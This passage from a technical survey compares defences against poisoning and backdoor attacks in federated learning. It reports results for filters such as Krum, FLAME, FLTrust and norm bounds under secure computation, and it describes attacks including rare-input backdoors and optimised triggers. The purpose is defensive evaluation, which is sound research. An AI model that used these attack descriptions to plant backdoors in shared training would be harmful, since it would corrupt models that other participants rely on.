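The comparison with Giskard showed that noise from the clients makes poisoned updates harder to find, and a rough calculation shows how much harder.

If updates have a length of at most 2, two updates can differ by at most 4. For ε = 1 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, a standard formula then gives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 19.4 per parameter. Adding this noise to an update with 11 million parameters typically increases its length to about 64,000. The squared distance between two noisy updates varies randomly by about 3.5 million, while the true squared distance is at most 16, so Krum would select clients almost at random.

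A norm bound is weakened even more, because it would have to rise from 2 to more than 64,000 to let honest clients pass. An attacker who adds no noise could then send a poisoned update of that length. With 100 clients, a single attacker could move the average by 640 instead of 0.02.

If the servers see only the sum, each of 100 clients can add a tenth of the noise, because the noise accumulates in the sum, but squared distances would still vary by about 35,000. Hou and colleagues regard the filtering of noisy updates as an open problem.

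Mai and colleagues tested noise as a defence in its own right. On CIFAR-10 photographs, noise from the clients reduced accuracy from 76% to 14% without any attack. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 87% without attackers to 13% when a tenth of the clients sent random vectors. Noise added centrally did less harm, leaving 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell to 12% when a tenth of the clients sent random vectors.

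The servers can instead filter the noiseless updates under MPC and jointly add noise to the result, as FLiPD's servers do. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 19.4 in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.19 in the average of 100 clients. The filter makes the required noise harder to calculate, because one client's update can change which others the filter accepts, and the noise has to cover that effect too.

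## Whether the affordable filters stop poisoning

Running a filter exactly under MPC doesn't change which updates it accepts. He and colleagues proved this for distance-based filters in their exactness lemma. Researchers can therefore test a filter's strength on plain updates, without MPC.

### Fourteen rules and seven attacks

Gehlhar and colleagues compared plain averaging with 13 filters before choosing one to run under MPC. Six of their 30 clients were malicious, and the model was the small classifier for smartphone motion data. The attackers swapped labels, planted a backdoor with a scaled-up update, or sent updates optimised against Krum, the trimmed mean or FLTrust. They also used Min-Max and Min-Sum, which target no particular filter and keep the poisoned updates about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to each other. The table gives each rule's accuracy without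 attackers and under the attack that hurt it most.

| Rule | No attack | Worst case | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | 0.97 | 0.95 | Min-Max, FLTrust attack |
| FLAME | 0.95 | 0.94 | Min-Max |
| FLTrust | 0.96 | 0.92 | Min-Max |
| SignGuard | 0.96 | 0.88 | swapped labels |
| FLOD | 0.92 | 0.87 | Min-Max |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.85 | trimmed-mean attack |
| Romoa | 0.96 | 0.78 | swapped labels |
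| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.71 | trimmed-mean attack |
| Plain averaging | 0.97 | 0.69 | trimmed-mean attack |
| Krum | 0.88 | 0.65 | Krum attack |
| FLARE | 0.94 | 0.63 | swapped labels |
| ShieldFL | 0.94 | 0.33 | Krum attack |
| FoolsGold | 0.79 | 0.31 | swapped labels |
| CONTRA | 0.94 | 0.02 | swapped labels |

Only DnC, FLAME and FLTrust always kept accuracy within 0.05 of the 0.97 that plain averaging reached without attackers. CONTRA's accuracy of 0.02 is far below the 0.17 expected from guessing at random among six activities. The model had apparently learned the attackers' swapped labels, so CONTRA must have favoured the malicious clients.

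Of the three remaining filters, FLTrust suits MPC best because it evaluates each client separately, while FLAME compares all 435 pairs of clients. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the clients whose updates lie farthest along it, which takes a long chain of multiplications and divisions that the servers cannot run in parallel.

DnC may be the better choice for a large model because it examines only 2,000 randomly chosen parameters in each of five passes. With 30 clients, its inner products take about 4.7 million multiplications however long the updates are, while FLTrust needs about a billion for 11 million parameters. Gehlhar and colleagues' model was too small to show this advantage.

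The comparison leaves out the norm bound, the filter with the lowest overhead. It also measures only accuracy on ordinary inputs, so plain averaging's score of 0.95 under the backdoor attack doesn't show whether the backdoor worked.

### Backdoors aimed at rare inputs

*RoFL* tests the norm bound against backdoors. One malicious client took part in every training round, alongside 29 or 39 honest ones, while the server enforced the median-based bound. When the attacker tried to make the model misread ordinary sevens as ones, the backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. When the attacker targeted only European-style sevens, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. A similar attack on photographs, which labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

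Honest clients quickly undo a backdoor on common inputs because their own data contradict it. Few of them hold examples that would correct a backdoor on rare inputs, so the attacker can build it up slowly with updates of ordinary length. The inputs don't have to be naturally rare, since adding a small pixel pattern to common images made them rare enough for the attack to succeed.

RoFL's developers still consider norm bounds worthwhile, because a single scaled-up update no longer works and a slow attack requires taking part in many rounds. They estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. That is reassuring for a keyboard maker, but not for a group of 30 hospitals, where one corrupt hospital takes part in every round. Jiang and colleagues, whose AlphaFL enforces a norm bound, acknowledge the same weakness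 and add that attackers can occasionally weaken their attacks to avoid detection.

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether more elaborate filters do better. They compromised 10 of 100 clients, drew 10 clients at random per round and attacked an already trained model for 300 rounds. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged over 30 rounds. In the first column, all attackers sent scaled-up updates in a single round. The optimised trigger is a pattern the attackers tune to the current model.

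| Rule | Scaled-up, one round | Pixel pattern | Rare inputs | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 46.6% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 32.5% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | not reported | 12.2% | 35.4% | 100% |
| FLAME | not reported | 84.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 60.8% |

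Norm clipping eliminated the scaled-up attack but did nothing against the rare-input backdoor. Krum and Multi-Krum reduced that backdoor by less than a third, even though Multi-Krum was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round. On handwritten characters, the rare-input backdoor worked 88% to 97% of the time under plain averaging and six of the seven filters in the main comparison. No filter can fully stop the optimised trigger, because it worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers sent any poisoned updates.

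The exception was the robust learning rate, which reverses the server's step for any parameter when too few clients agree on the direction. It needs only the sum of the clients' signs for each parameter, so it could run under MPC without comparing clients. But it isn't reliable, because the rare-input backdoor on photographs still reached 100% success in at least one round. The rule probably also reverses useful changes that only a few honest clients contribute.

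### Filtering shortened updates

ABBR's random projection distorts the distances between updates, which could let poisoned updates through. Zhang and colleagues ran Multi-Krum, FLAME and two other filters, FABA and FoolsGold, on full-length and shortened updates. They tested six attacks on four image datasets, with 2 of 10 clients malicious.

For Multi-Krum, FABA and FLAME, the two versions performed almost identically. The rare-input backdoor on CIFAR-10 worked 3% to 4% of the time in both. Raising the share of attackers to 50%, skewing the clients' data and varying the projected length between 1,000 and 10,000 made little difference to which updates these filters caught. The largest loss was in FLAME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack, which fell from 77.9% to 75.4%. Nearly doubling the projected length raised it to 76.9%.

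With the projection and ABBR's extra clipping step, the success rate of one backdoor against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 2.7%. The clipping, which cuts unusually long updates down to the length of the shortest one, caused the drop, since FoolsGold accepted every malicious update both with and without the projection. FoolsGold would probably have done as well with the same clipping and no projection.

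Zhang and colleagues also designed two attacks for an adversary who knows the filter and every honest model. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10% without a defence. It was 81.4% with FLAME and at least 81.2% with the shortened version. They designed the attacks to distort the average or exploit the clipping bound, not to plant a backdoor or hide malicious changes in the directions that the projection loses.

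### Attacks and defences from 2026

Most attacks in these tests rely on malicious clients coordinating their updates, but *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) showed that an attack can work without coordination. Each compromised client sees only its own data and the global models it receives. It pushes its update in a harmful direction while staying within the variation it estimates for honest updates. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% to 17% under FLAME, from 82% to 60% under Multi-Krum and from 80% to 71% under FLTrust.

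FLTrust lost less than nine points to this attack on every dataset in the main comparison. Poisoned updates that blend in with the honest ones still have to point the same way as FLTrust's reference. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where an operator can collect clean data, and Multi-Krum where it can't, if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the root dataset with a few clients that the server knows to be honest. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, clusters them and keeps the cluster nearest the known honest clients. A small generative model adds artificial points at the edge of that cluster so that honest updates slightly outside can join it. With 12 of 20 clients malicious, EnCAgg kept about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Min-Max, while FLTrust and six other rules fell below 20%.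 It also reached 94.7% against an attack that puts its harmful changes in the directions the clustering ignores, compared with 70% to 76% for the others.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues give no figures for MPC, but the method looks feasible. The servers can compute the two-dimensional projection from the inner products between updates, so the traffic that grows with model size is about the same as for Krum's distances. Training a generative model on hidden values would be slow, but removing that model reduced performance by only about 0.1 points in a test on news recommendations. Trust is the larger obstacle, because someone must vouch for the known clients, and an attacker who compromises them controls the filter.

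### Honest clients that look like attackers

A client whose users write European-style sevens and label them correctly sends an unusual update, as does an attacker who labels the same sevens as ones. A filter that only compares updates has little basis for telling the two apart. RoFL's developers conclude that norm bounds can't stop backdoors that target rare inputs without also making the model worse at learning unusual data.

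Krum and the median reduce the model's performance even when nobody attacks. In the EnCAgg tests, plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Krum 73.5% and the median 62.1%. For news recommendations, Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured how often the model ranked an article that a reader clicked above one the reader ignored, where guessing gives 50%. Plain averaging scored 65.2%, the median 54.1% and Krum 52.9%, so both filters lost most of the model's improvement over guessing.

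Rejecting honest clients can also help an attacker. In the BackFed tests with the rare-input backdoor, only 2.6% of the updates that FLAME rejected were malicious, and it rejected only 7% of all malicious updates. These figures imply that FLAME rejected about four of the ten updates per round, which is the most it can reject because it always keeps a majority. A single attacker among the remaining six has a weight of one sixth instead of one tenth, which probably explains why the backdoor worked more often under FLAME than under plain averaging.

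FLTrust depends on how representative its root dataset is. When Mouri and colleagues made one class increasingly dominant in that dataset, accuracy on shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. Filters that test updates on the clients' own data, such as SLVR, can recognise unusual but useful updates only if some of the clients chosen to supply test data have similar examples.

### How many attackers a filter can withstand

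Krum and FLAME need a majority of honest clients in every round, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority in the whole population. With ten clients per round, Krum can withstand three attackers. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, about one round in nine includes four or more attackers. Drawing 100 clients from a large population with the same malicious share makes it practically impossible for attackers to exceed Krum's limit, but it raises the number of pairs of updates to compare from 45 to 4,950.

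A norm bound has no fixed limit on the share of malicious clients it can withstand, but it becomes less effective as that share grows. In RoFL's tests on digits, the backdoor on ordinary sevens almost never worked when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7%.

FLTrust and EnCAgg can in principle withstand a malicious majority because they rely on representative data or clients known to be honest. An operator who has neither must assume that the share of attackers stays below some limit, and no protocol can check that assumption while the updates are hidden.

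### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Supporters of low-overhead filters argue that norm bounds stop the attacks that matter in practice, while supporters of more complex filters point to the backdoors that get past those bounds. The published tests can't settle the dispute because their results conflict, even for the same filter.

| Filter and attack | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
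| FLAME, rare-input backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 4% success (Zhang and colleagues, 20% malicious) | 58% success (Dao and colleagues, 10% malicious) |
| FLAME, Min-Max, motion data, 20% malicious | loses 1 point (Gehlhar and colleagues) | loses 55 points (Mouri and colleagues) |
| FLTrust, Min-Max, CIFAR-10 | loses 8 points (Mouri and colleagues, 20% malicious) | loses 27 points (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 10% malicious) |

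The two tests on motion data used the same number of clients, but their learning rates differed by a factor of 250. The filters may have differed too, since Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as a threshold on each update's distance from the global model, whereas the original clusters clients by angle. Errors in the code also make the results harder to compare. When Dao and colleagues corrected one in the published version of an attack, the attack became much weaker.

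A decisive experiment would run a norm bound, the robust learning rate, Multi-Krum, FLAME, DnC, FLTrust and a test on client data against the same attacks, using the same models and naturally uneven data. The attacks should include a scaled-up update, a backdoor for rare inputs that is inserted gradually, and an attack tailored to each filter, with 1%, 5% and 20% of clients malicious. The experiment should measure accuracy, backdoor success, how many honest updates each filter rejects, and how well the model works for clients with unusual data.

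Each filter would also have to run under MPC, with preprocessing and online traffic reported together for both two and three servers. The conclusion could depend on the number of servers. With three replicated servers, a norm bound would use almost as much traffic as Multi-Krum's distances. With two servers and no dealer, a richer filter has to stop enough additional attacks to justify its extra traffic.

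Much of the software needed to test the filters already exists. BackFed provides 14 attacks and 17 defences, and Gehlhar and colleagues' framework connects ordinary training code to MP-SPDZ. If the more complex filters let through as many slow backdoors as the norm bound when a realistic share of clients are attackers, the only argument for using them would be protection against untargeted attacks.
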